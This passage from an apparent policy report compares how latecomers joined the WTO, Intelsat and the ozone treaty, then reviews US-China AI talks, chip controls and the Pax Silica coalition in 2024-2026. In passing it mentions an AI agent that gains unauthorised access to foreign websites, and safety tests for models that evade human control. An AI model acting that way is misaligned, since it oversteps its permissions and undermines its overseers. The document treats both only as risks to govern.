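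China also gained from the delay. It kept control over the pace of its reforms, cutting its average tariff from above 40 per cent in the early 1990s to about 15 per cent by 2001. Foreign companies that wanted to sell in China lobbied their own governments to admit it to the WTO, which probably helped Beijing resist harsher terms. China could manage outside the WTO in the meantime because the United States charged its goods ordinary tariffs, although after 1989 Congress threatened every year to end this treatment.

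On balance, the delay seems to have harmed China, but not greatly. The United States imposed duties under the special safeguard only once, and Chinese exports more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2009. That growth suggests that China may have lost more from the years without secure market access than from the clauses in the protocol.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

In the early 1960s, Western European countries wanted to use communications satellites but could not yet build or launch their own. The United States could do both and wanted a single worldwide system. Its representative was Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* describes Comsat as the dominant participant in the negotiations that created Intelsat in 1964. The Europeans expected to catch up, so they wanted the first agreement to be provisional.

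Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each participant paid a share of the system's estimated $200 million cost and received the same share of ownership and votes. Comsat, which also managed the system, had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each.

The voting rules gave the smaller members some protection. On the most important questions, a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so Comsat needed the support of at least two partners. But the others could never outvote Comsat. Although new members' shares reduced everyone else's in proportion, newcomers together could take no more than 17 per cent, so Comsat's share could not fall from 61 per cent to below 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61).

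In return, the members got a timetable for renegotiation. Their joint committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The parties would try to bring the new agreement into force by January 1970. The agreement had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy. A member that disliked the result could leave on three months' notice after settling its debts.

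Members could also use inventions from jointly financed contracts without paying royalties, and the managers had to spread contracts among member countries when bids were comparable. This made early entry less risky for a country that hoped to build its own satellites. In terms of the earlier worked example, the first terms were unlikely to persist, and membership did not obviously slow a follower's progress.

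The text guaranteed a conference, but not that it would reach an agreement. The interim agreement remained in force until a new one replaced it, so the United States could have kept its majority by stalling.

By the time the negotiating conference met, Intelsat had some 69 members, up from 11 at the start. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator interviewed by the COMSAT History Project, recalled that the members wanted a more international organisation. They reached agreement in 1971. The final text, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. Comsat lost its majority and later its role as manager, and no country could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the new board. The United States remained the dominant power, according to SNAC's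 *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*.

The renegotiation of the satellite agreement gave the early members a real improvement but not equality. The United States had reasons to make concessions, since it needed other countries' traffic and investment for a worldwide system, and the Europeans were working on their own satellites. A promise to renegotiate may be worth much less when the leading state does not need its partners.

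The Europeans also still depended on American rockets as Intelsat members. The United States agreed to launch the French and West German Symphonie satellites, the first in 1974, only on condition that they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened European support for Ariane, a rocket Europe could launch without American permission. A state that joins a US-led AI regime might likewise get a vote on the rules and still rely on the United States for chips.

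The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. Intelsat's shares broadly followed international telephone traffic, of which the Soviet Union had little, so it would have had a small vote in an organisation that an American company managed. It was able to refuse because it already had its own satellites and rockets. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight other socialist countries, each of which had one vote. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat, but Moscow could still use Intelsat without joining. The improved hotline between Moscow and Washington, which began operating in 1978, used both an Intelsat link and a Soviet satellite system.

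### Free riding and Barrett's stability conditions

Intelsat could deny service to a country that did not pay, but the ozone layer protects every country. A government can therefore benefit when others give up harmful chemicals without doing so itself, which economists call free riding. The economist Scott Barrett studied which environmental treaties can last despite the incentive to free ride.

In his work, an agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first devised these conditions to study price-fixing cartels (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*). In the standard models, only two or three countries join an environmental treaty unless it offers some further incentive.

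A simplified version of the model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows why a country may not cut pollution alone, even when every country would gain if all of them did. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 2.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that acted alone would lose 1.5. If all ten cut pollution, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

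With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would each get −0.5 by continuing, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. Each member therefore stays. An outsider already gets 3 without contributing and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty is stable with three members, although all ten countries would be far better off if they all joined.

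Trade limits can change this. Suppose we extend Barrett's model so that an outsider loses 0.4 for each member that stops trading with it, while members lose nothing from the ban.

| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving, no trade limits | Payoff from leaving, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 5.4 |

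Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join only if enough others do. Among ten countries without trade limits, a member of any treaty larger than three does better by leaving. With trade limits, five countries that join together will stay, and each remaining country gains by following until all ten have joined. A treaty of three is still stable, however, so the countries need some way to get from three members to five.

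The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals, set a minimum size so that no country would carry the costs of a treaty too small to work. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals.

The members also banned trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals, and later in products containing them. Brack, who studied these rules, notes that they exempted non-members that could show they were complying anyway. Brack also notes that the negotiators later disagreed about the rules' purpose, as some had wanted above all to make countries join and others to keep chemical production from moving abroad.

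The second purpose made the threat to stop trading more believable. Carrying out such a threat often hurts the country that made it, so the target may doubt it. Here, members had their own reason to block imports, because those imports would have undone their cuts and taken business from their companies. Barrett (2008) judges in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat was so credible that members never had to act on it.

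An embargo on AI chips could have the same advantage, because members of a regime like the one in the MIRI draft would want to keep chips from an outsider whether or not the embargo persuaded it to join. An unrestricted programme elsewhere would defeat the purpose of their own limits. The threat would be weaker against a country that makes its own chips, and few states would stop all trade with China to enforce a rule about training runs.

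In Barrett's model, many countries can sustain a treaty without outside incentives only when each gains little from it. Nearly universal membership can therefore be a sign that a treaty requires little of its members. If the cost of cutting pollution in the example rose from 2.5 to 8.5, nine of the ten countries would join, but the total gain from full cooperation would fall from 75 to 15.

### How China and India entered the ozone treaty

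Developing countries could delay their cuts under the Montreal Protocol by ten years if they used less than 300 grams of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. China and India qualified but still refused to join. They said richer countries had caused the problem and should pay the full cost of switching to substitutes.

China and India's refusal to join the Montreal Protocol worried its members because both countries expected to use many more refrigerators. By 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs, the main chemicals the protocol controlled, and India had four. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) cites projections that growing use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world production from its 1986 level even if all four followed the rules. The protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries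 was enough by itself to allow too much growth.

China proposed an international fund in 1989, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to one in London in June 1990. The fund would pay the "incremental costs" of compliance, which are the extra costs a country bears by giving up the chemicals. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that the fund could spend up to $240 million in its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

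Control over the money also mattered, and the fund's first executive committee had seven developing countries and seven others. The amended treaty dealt with access to the substitute technologies. India had fought for that access because it feared depending on foreign suppliers for chemicals it could not make.

Pfluger writes that China and India signed that same week, but according to UNEP, their delegates promised only to recommend that their governments join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. China moved faster partly because its exporters wanted the new technology and its environment agency stood to gain influence by administering the money. India's users were mostly small businesses, many of them barely profitable, and its officials were not sure how to find them all.

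Pfluger considers the payments the main reason for both decisions. The trade limits also influenced India. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how India's potential market shrank as its trading partners joined, which resembles Gruber's account of entry under pressure. The effects of the two incentives are hard to separate because the ban on buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty began only in 1990, a few months before the London meeting. The fund cost the richer countries little compared with what they got. By July 2007 they had paid in $2.27 billion, according to Barrett, and every large country was in the treaty.

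Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico joined before the fund existed and did not lose by it. They qualified for the same payments and took seats on the first executive committee, which China and India could not do as outsiders. Joining early is therefore less risky if later improvements also apply to early members. But these early members benefited because China and India stayed out and bargained for the fund. If all developing countries had joined in 1987, they would have had much less leverage to obtain it.

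### When latecomers paid and when others paid them

| Latecomer | Terms it got | What the members lost while it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| China in the WTO | Extra obligations, some lasting twelve years or more | Better access to the Chinese market |
| Countries that joined Intelsat after 1964 | A small share at first, then more influence under the 1971 agreement | Some traffic and investment |
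| China and India in the Montreal Protocol | Delayed cuts and payment of their costs | Potentially, much of the benefit of their own cuts |

The harm a latecomer could do from outside explains the difference better than its size, because China was growing quickly during both the trade and the ozone talks. WTO members could keep trading with one another whatever China did. But Chinese and Indian factories could have cancelled out the ozone members' efforts, so those members had a strong reason to pay.

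The decision rules also affected what countries had to concede to join. Every WTO member could press an applicant for concessions that would benefit that member, so the demands accumulated. In the ozone treaty, countries bargained over the common text, and a country could join by accepting it. In Intelsat, the promised conference let existing members improve their position without leaving first. The MIRI draft does not specify which of these procedures a late entrant would face.

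By this reasoning, China could expect better terms for accepting a ceiling on training runs than for joining a club that buys American chips and models, though probably only while it still had a programme worth limiting. For a country with no frontier programme and no role in making chips, both kinds of regime look more like the WTO. The members would lose little if such a country stayed out, so it has more reason to join while they still want more members. Proposals to share the benefits of AI would help it only if the leading powers valued its membership enough to share them.

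### How far these cases apply to national security

A government can learn a good deal from these agreements about the commercial side of an AI regime, such as access to chips, shares in joint data centres and the terms for late members, but much less about whether China would accept limits on a technology that might decide a war.

States can usually survive a bad trade deal. China grew richer throughout its years under the special safeguard, and the Europeans put up with Comsat's majority because the worst likely result was expensive telephone calls. But if a rival gained a decisive military advantage during a five-year interim period under an AI regime, the promised renegotiation would come too late.

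Compensating countries for joining is also harder in AI than it was for ozone. Richer countries could give China refrigerator technology as well as money without making themselves less safe. The most attractive compensation for a follower in AI would be chips or research methods, which could also help it overtake the leader. Accountants could estimate the cost of replacing a CFC factory, partly because substitutes were already becoming available, but nobody could put a similar price on an AI system that a country agreed not to build.

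Security concerns affected even commercial satellite services. Rockets that launched satellites could also carry warheads, the United States restricted how its partners could use its launchers, and the Soviet Union formed its own organisation. An American regime that sold AI services and limited military capabilities could divide countries in the same way, with states that wanted the services joining early and the strongest rival building an alternative.

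## What China has said and done

In May 2026 China agreed to hold government talks with the United States about AI. In September it accepted an American proposal for a channel the two countries could use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The United States has not publicly offered China binding rules on training runs, so China's actions show only how it responds to proposals that require very little of it. They are weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit on its best models.

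Chinese officials have also said that they want governments to negotiate AI rules at the United Nations, and they insist that every country has an equal right to develop AI.

### Equal rights and the United Nations

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Under its short list of principles, every country may develop and use AI on equal terms, whatever its size or political system. China opposes exclusive groups based on ideology, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to disrupt AI supply chains. The initiative does not name the United States, but the US had imposed its broad chip controls a year earlier. China also wants AI to remain under human control and to be tested in proportion to its risk, and it supports UN talks on an international body to govern AI.

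China published its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Many of the points are about spreading AI more widely, through data centres, open-source models and training for developing countries. On safety, the plan recommends risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems, and shared information about threats. It backs a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN dialogue among governments. China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. Neither the initiative nor the plan provides for a compute threshold or data-centre inspections.

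An equal right to develop AI is compatible with a limit that binds everyone equally. It is harder to reconcile with the MIRI draft, which would halt progress while the United States had the better models. Plan A would fit that right better, because China could catch up under the shared limit.

China has consistently favoured the UN. In the Chinese State Council's account of talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Krasner's argument about power explains the appeal, since a state that can decide who takes part in a negotiation has already influenced the result. Most UN members are developing countries that worry about being shut out of AI, and many of them would support China against chip controls. China would want this forum whether it planned to accept limits eventually or to avoid them.

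In 1963, while building its first nuclear bomb, China demanded that every country give up nuclear weapons, but on AI it demands that every country be free to build. Both demands would have kept China from being locked in behind the leader, and bargaining theory predicts that a state that expects to rise will try to avoid that. However, a government gives up almost nothing by stating a principle. China also took a stand on principle over the ozone treaty, then joined once richer countries agreed to pay.

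Xi's own statements in 2026 were more practical. During his visit to Washington in September, he told Trump that their governments could continue their dialogue and jointly guard against the misuse of AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, he asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

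China still objects to exclusive groups. On 16 November, a day after the United States announced an AI supply-chain declaration with nine partners, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that nobody should divide countries by ideology or form closed circles in AI (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Beijing has therefore rejected an American supply club more clearly in public than any other kind of regime, and it has said much less about a joint limit.

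### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In late 2024 the United States convened a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose writer has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, lists this as one sign that official contact had stalled. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association during an international summit in Paris.

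The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes, while its members carry out their own research and testing. Britain's AISI, by comparison, is part of the government and tests models itself. The association cannot force a Chinese company to hand over a model or report an accident.

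The association may still be useful to a government considering a regime, because it gives foreign institutes technical people to talk to. According to Geopolitechs, some Americans complained that China sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials to Geneva, and that the meeting did not seriously deal with frontier risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks an incident channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions.

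The association's experts could change which dangers Chinese officials take seriously, and on Jervis's view of institutions, this could be its main effect. We can't infer from the association's creation whether China intends to join a regime, because a government that planned to hold out and promote its own standards would need the same experts.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 was the first between the American and Chinese governments devoted to AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese side called it "in-depth, professional and constructive". American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and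 constructive exchanges on AI*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, also describes China as taking a firm stance on those restrictions.

Two weeks later, *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024) argued in another state newspaper that the dialogue should become regular. The governments did not hold a second meeting in the next two years.

The two governments did reach one understanding in that time. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch its missiles, and the agreement involved no inspection. A state that expected to catch up had no reason to refuse, because the commitment would not affect its progress, and a state that wanted American restraint would have accepted it too. The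 Lima statement therefore shows that Beijing is willing to make a commitment about AI with Washington, but not which of these two motives it had.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States revived the subject on 24 April 2026, when a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had alarmed the American government. On 7 May a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead the Chinese side in talks on AI, and the ministry said it had no information.

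The leaders agreed to the talks the following week. On 19 May the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes him describing the countries as "two leading AI powers", which gives China equal rank. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, ranked one above the other in September, when he said he wanted more transparency between the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

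Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. By the end of that week, both governments had announced the agreement. The White House text, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, is almost the same as the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

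| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel |

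The two sides differed most over the name. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry kept its own term and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither government's passage defines an incident or requires a government to report one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

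Analysts had to suggest the details. According to VOA, Triolo expects that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

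By the logic of the earlier worked example, even a state sure of catching up should join a channel like this, because it has almost no lock-in and does not slow a follower's progress. Ikenberry likewise expects a nondemocratic rival to accept shallow commitments. The speed with which the two governments agreed fits Fearon's model of durable agreements, since they had no binding terms to bargain over.

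### What the November meeting produced

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said the new dialogue would advance there. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Reports of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held one. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact.

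On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump also told an interviewer that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The quotation appears in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. At the summit Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A Chinese official reading these statements together could reasonably doubt that a serious offer was coming.

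Bessent said on the same day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the summit. Bessent first described it broadly, saying humans would take part in any military decision that AI makes, which could include a single drone's choice of target. He also described it more narrowly, saying no major military operation should begin without a person involved. A government could comply with the narrower version and still automate nearly everything after the order to attack.

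China gave yet another version. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the countries should keep AI under human control, with no mention of weapons. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian report on the Chinese account of the meeting, gives much the same wording. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 Lima one, but it is weaker in form because both governments published the same commitment in 2024.

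Both militaries also have reasons to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. The American Secretary of War announced a new command for autonomous warfare seven weeks before the summit. Where speed decides battles, a rule that slows decisions would be believable only if compliance could be inspected, and nobody has suggested how to do that for this rule.

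### Talking while the chip controls tightened

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump at the airport with a hug, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of their talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Beijing wanted to stop further controls and saw Trump as its best hope.

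Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power explains this better than Ikenberry's theory does. Washington had worsened China's outside option, and China tried to keep it from getting worse still. Ikenberry's theory fits poorly because China became more cooperative just after the United States had shown less restraint. China also has some power to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

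China's chip purchases may be better evidence of its intentions than its diplomacy. The H200, an older Nvidia processor, was the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, yet US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his judgement that China is probably many years behind in chips. He had a political interest in making the controls look harmless. But if he was right about the orders, China was giving up useful computing power now to depend less on the United States later. A state would do this whether it intended to hold out or wanted a stronger position before signing. Bargaining theory explains either choice better than trust in American restraint does.

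### Chinese arguments against accepting rules now

The Geopolitechs article on Mythos, published before the May summit, gives the fullest account of the case for waiting. It attributes most of the arguments to unnamed Chinese experts and observers, so it is hard to judge how many people share these views or how close those people are to the government.

Some of these observers say the United States proposes talks to constrain its rivals when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is large. On this view, an American offer is a sign that China is catching up and should wait. The history only partly fits this pattern. Washington offered the Baruch Plan when it had a nuclear monopoly, although on terms that protected its position for as long as possible. In September 2026, Trump agreed to the incident channel while claiming a lead of at least a year. CBS News' *Trump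 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that a country in the lead has no reason to "open it up" to others. He may have been wrong about the size of the lead, but a belief that it was small was not his reason for negotiating.

Chinese policy analysts also doubt that US safety proposals are sincere when the United States treats AI as a zero-sum contest and keeps tightening its chip controls. The controls continued through every round of talks in 2026, and American officials kept them out of the September negotiation. If China accepted a limit on training runs while the controls remained, it would be subject to both. A Chinese negotiator could address this objection by demanding some relief from the chip controls as a condition of agreement. China likewise set conditions for joining the ozone treaty.

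The objection about American politics is harder to answer. Many Chinese observers think Congress or a later administration could undermine any agreement. Geopolitechs adds a worry that Patell and Guest's account of changing governments does not include. If China made real concessions, a hostile administration could use the agreement's inspections to portray China as secretive or in breach. China would then have lost time and supplied the evidence for new sanctions. The MIRI draft offers some protection by requiring a member that leaves to give up its large chip clusters, but nobody could make the United States do so.

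In an online comment below the article, an anonymous reader makes the argument about lock-in most directly, writing that China should not risk "becoming locked into agreements" that the Americans could not guarantee against a change of leadership. Nothing indicates that the reader is Chinese.

Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let American intelligence collect information about Chinese companies and government projects. They would probably refuse access to a model's code, data and internal numbers, but without that access each side might have to rely on the other's promises. The MIRI draft would require some of this access, since developers of mid-sized models would disclose their code to inspectors from both countries. China would find it easier to accept an agreement that only counted chips and measured the power use of data centres, although this would reveal less.

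Some analysts also worry about how a deal with Washington would look to other governments. China presents itself as a voice for developing countries and the UN, and a two-power regime would undercut that claim. A joint council with a veto would give China far more control than a UN body would, but it would closely resemble the exclusive groups that Chinese diplomats condemn.

Beijing reacted with more open hostility to calls for a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the United States and China should cooperate to pace frontier development, while warning that China must not become the dominant AI power. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Each government suspected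 that slowing down would favour the other, which in bargaining theory gives both a reason to wait.

### Chinese arguments for cooperating

Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing argue that talks would benefit China even during rivalry. They worry that one government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by the other. They also warn that AI could help small groups make biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. A separate CISS paper calls misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to begin, with cyberattacks and biology as the logical first topics.

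The argument about terrorists has a strategic advantage over a general appeal to safety, because each country depends on the other's controls, whichever of them is ahead. If only one country kept terrorists away from dangerous models, they could use the other's. China's open-weight models make the problem worse, because a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. That could give Beijing a reason to accept rules on release well before it would accept rules on training.

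Sun Chenghao, who also wrote the 2024 article in favour of regular dialogue, wants to build on the Lima statement. He proposes that other nuclear powers, including Britain, also commit to human control over nuclear weapons, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A colleague at the same Tsinghua centre calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She would start with exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents.

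The case for cooperation also includes influence over the rules. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), an October commentary from the state-run China Economic Net (中国经济网), argues that Chinese and US policies shape how the whole world governs AI. It wants the two countries to use their dialogue to help build global rules, and it criticises technological barriers. The argument resembles Ikenberry's account of weaker states that accept a leader's order in exchange for a voice in its institutions, but the commentary describes China as a co-author of the rules.

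These writers recommend talks, warnings and shared testing, but none of them argues for limiting China's own training runs. Opponents mostly object to binding constraints or intrusive inspection. A Chinese official could agree with both groups, and government policy in 2026 was consistent with both positions.

The public debate is also limited as evidence of the Chinese government's views. Scholars at leading Chinese universities may advise the government, but they write within boundaries it sets, and its internal discussions are secret. Stalin's apparent concession on nuclear inspection turned out to be partly a response to bad publicity. Outsiders cannot rule out that China's leaders support human control of AI for a similar reason, or that they hold a more cooperative position they have not yet revealed.

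### American readings and safety in parallel

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This matches the bargaining theory's account of a confident follower and the finding in Stafford and Trager's model that a follower just behind the leader prefers to race. However, McGuire inferred China's beliefs from the size of the gap and had no direct evidence of them.

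In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the American researchers Godek and Elmgren propose making the narrow agreements last through a standing forum modelled partly on regular US-China talks on safety at sea. They conclude from past experience that such forums survive when meetings follow a schedule, the subject stays narrow and each side gets some practical benefit.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment goes further in accepting that the two countries won't adopt common rules soon. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce the dangers of its own systems because it considered this necessary for its national security, whatever the other did. Their officials and experts would meet to exchange safety methods and learn how seriously the other side took each risk. Sheehan thinks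 binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present, and would treat any that emerged as a bonus.

The countries would share some techniques and withhold others. Sheehan gives the example of a method that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, which a country should want even an adversary to adopt. Tests for whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control would be especially valuable to share, although knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. He believes the United States could also learn from China, which already requires companies to register and test certain models and has detailed rules on chatbots and AI-generated content.

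Technical talks between the two countries require little trust. Sheehan expects American officials to disbelieve a Chinese assurance that a risk is being taken "very seriously", but they would learn from a long technical conversation whether the Chinese side had thought about the problem and built anything to address it. This would reduce the private information that Fearon considers one cause of failed bargains. The talks could also prepare for a stricter agreement, since shared safety research makes a pause last longer in Gan's model.

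Sheehan opposes letting China trade safety measures for looser chip controls. He argues that a government that treated safety as a concession would pursue it half-heartedly. That is plausible for laboratory research, but less so for a limit on training runs, which inspectors could check whatever the government's motives were. Ruling out the trade also removes the incentive China is most likely to want, and payments helped bring it into the ozone treaty.

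Working in parallel avoids the decision about when to join, because neither country signs anything that could bind it after the balance of power changes. It suits measures that a country would take anyway, such as protecting hospitals from its own AI agents. But it gives the two governments no way to agree on measures that are worth taking only if both take them. In Gan's model, the leader can pause alone for a time, but a follower that did so would fall further behind.

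## What other states have said and done

Most governments that might join a frontier AI regime have no frontier programme, and waiting a few years would probably not give them one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places where no developer had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but the estimated compute for both is below that threshold.

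In the earlier worked example, a state with no chance of catching up can expect later terms worth 0.10, so it should accept today's 0.30. With a rival bidder, however, that state may still get a better offer later, either from Beijing or from a Washington worried about Beijing. If the first agreement is hard to leave, waiting is the better choice once the state expects later terms above about 0.34, only 12 per cent better than today's. If the state can sign with both sides without binding itself to either, it loses nothing by signing immediately. So far, the two main organisations competing for members have let governments sign with both on those terms.

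### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the chips, minerals, energy and data networks that AI needs. Early counts of its signatories differ. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists seven countries that adopted the declaration that month: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives eleven signatories.

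By late June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 countries and the European Union. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and mentions criticism that the coalition is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and imposes no specific duties. Its signatories want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, coordinate how they screen foreign investment, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies behind the AI economy. The text lists frontier models as an area for partnership but does not limit their training, and it has no voting rules, budget or withdrawal procedure.

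The December version, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that sentence. Some later signatories may therefore have received a text with slightly less emphasis on US leadership, which would be a very small benefit of waiting.

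Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the seven countries that had adopted the first declaration in Washington, plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The new declaration defines the technologies and infrastructure they intend to protect from "hostile actors" and commits them to setting up working groups, including one on AI security. It does not limit anyone's training runs.

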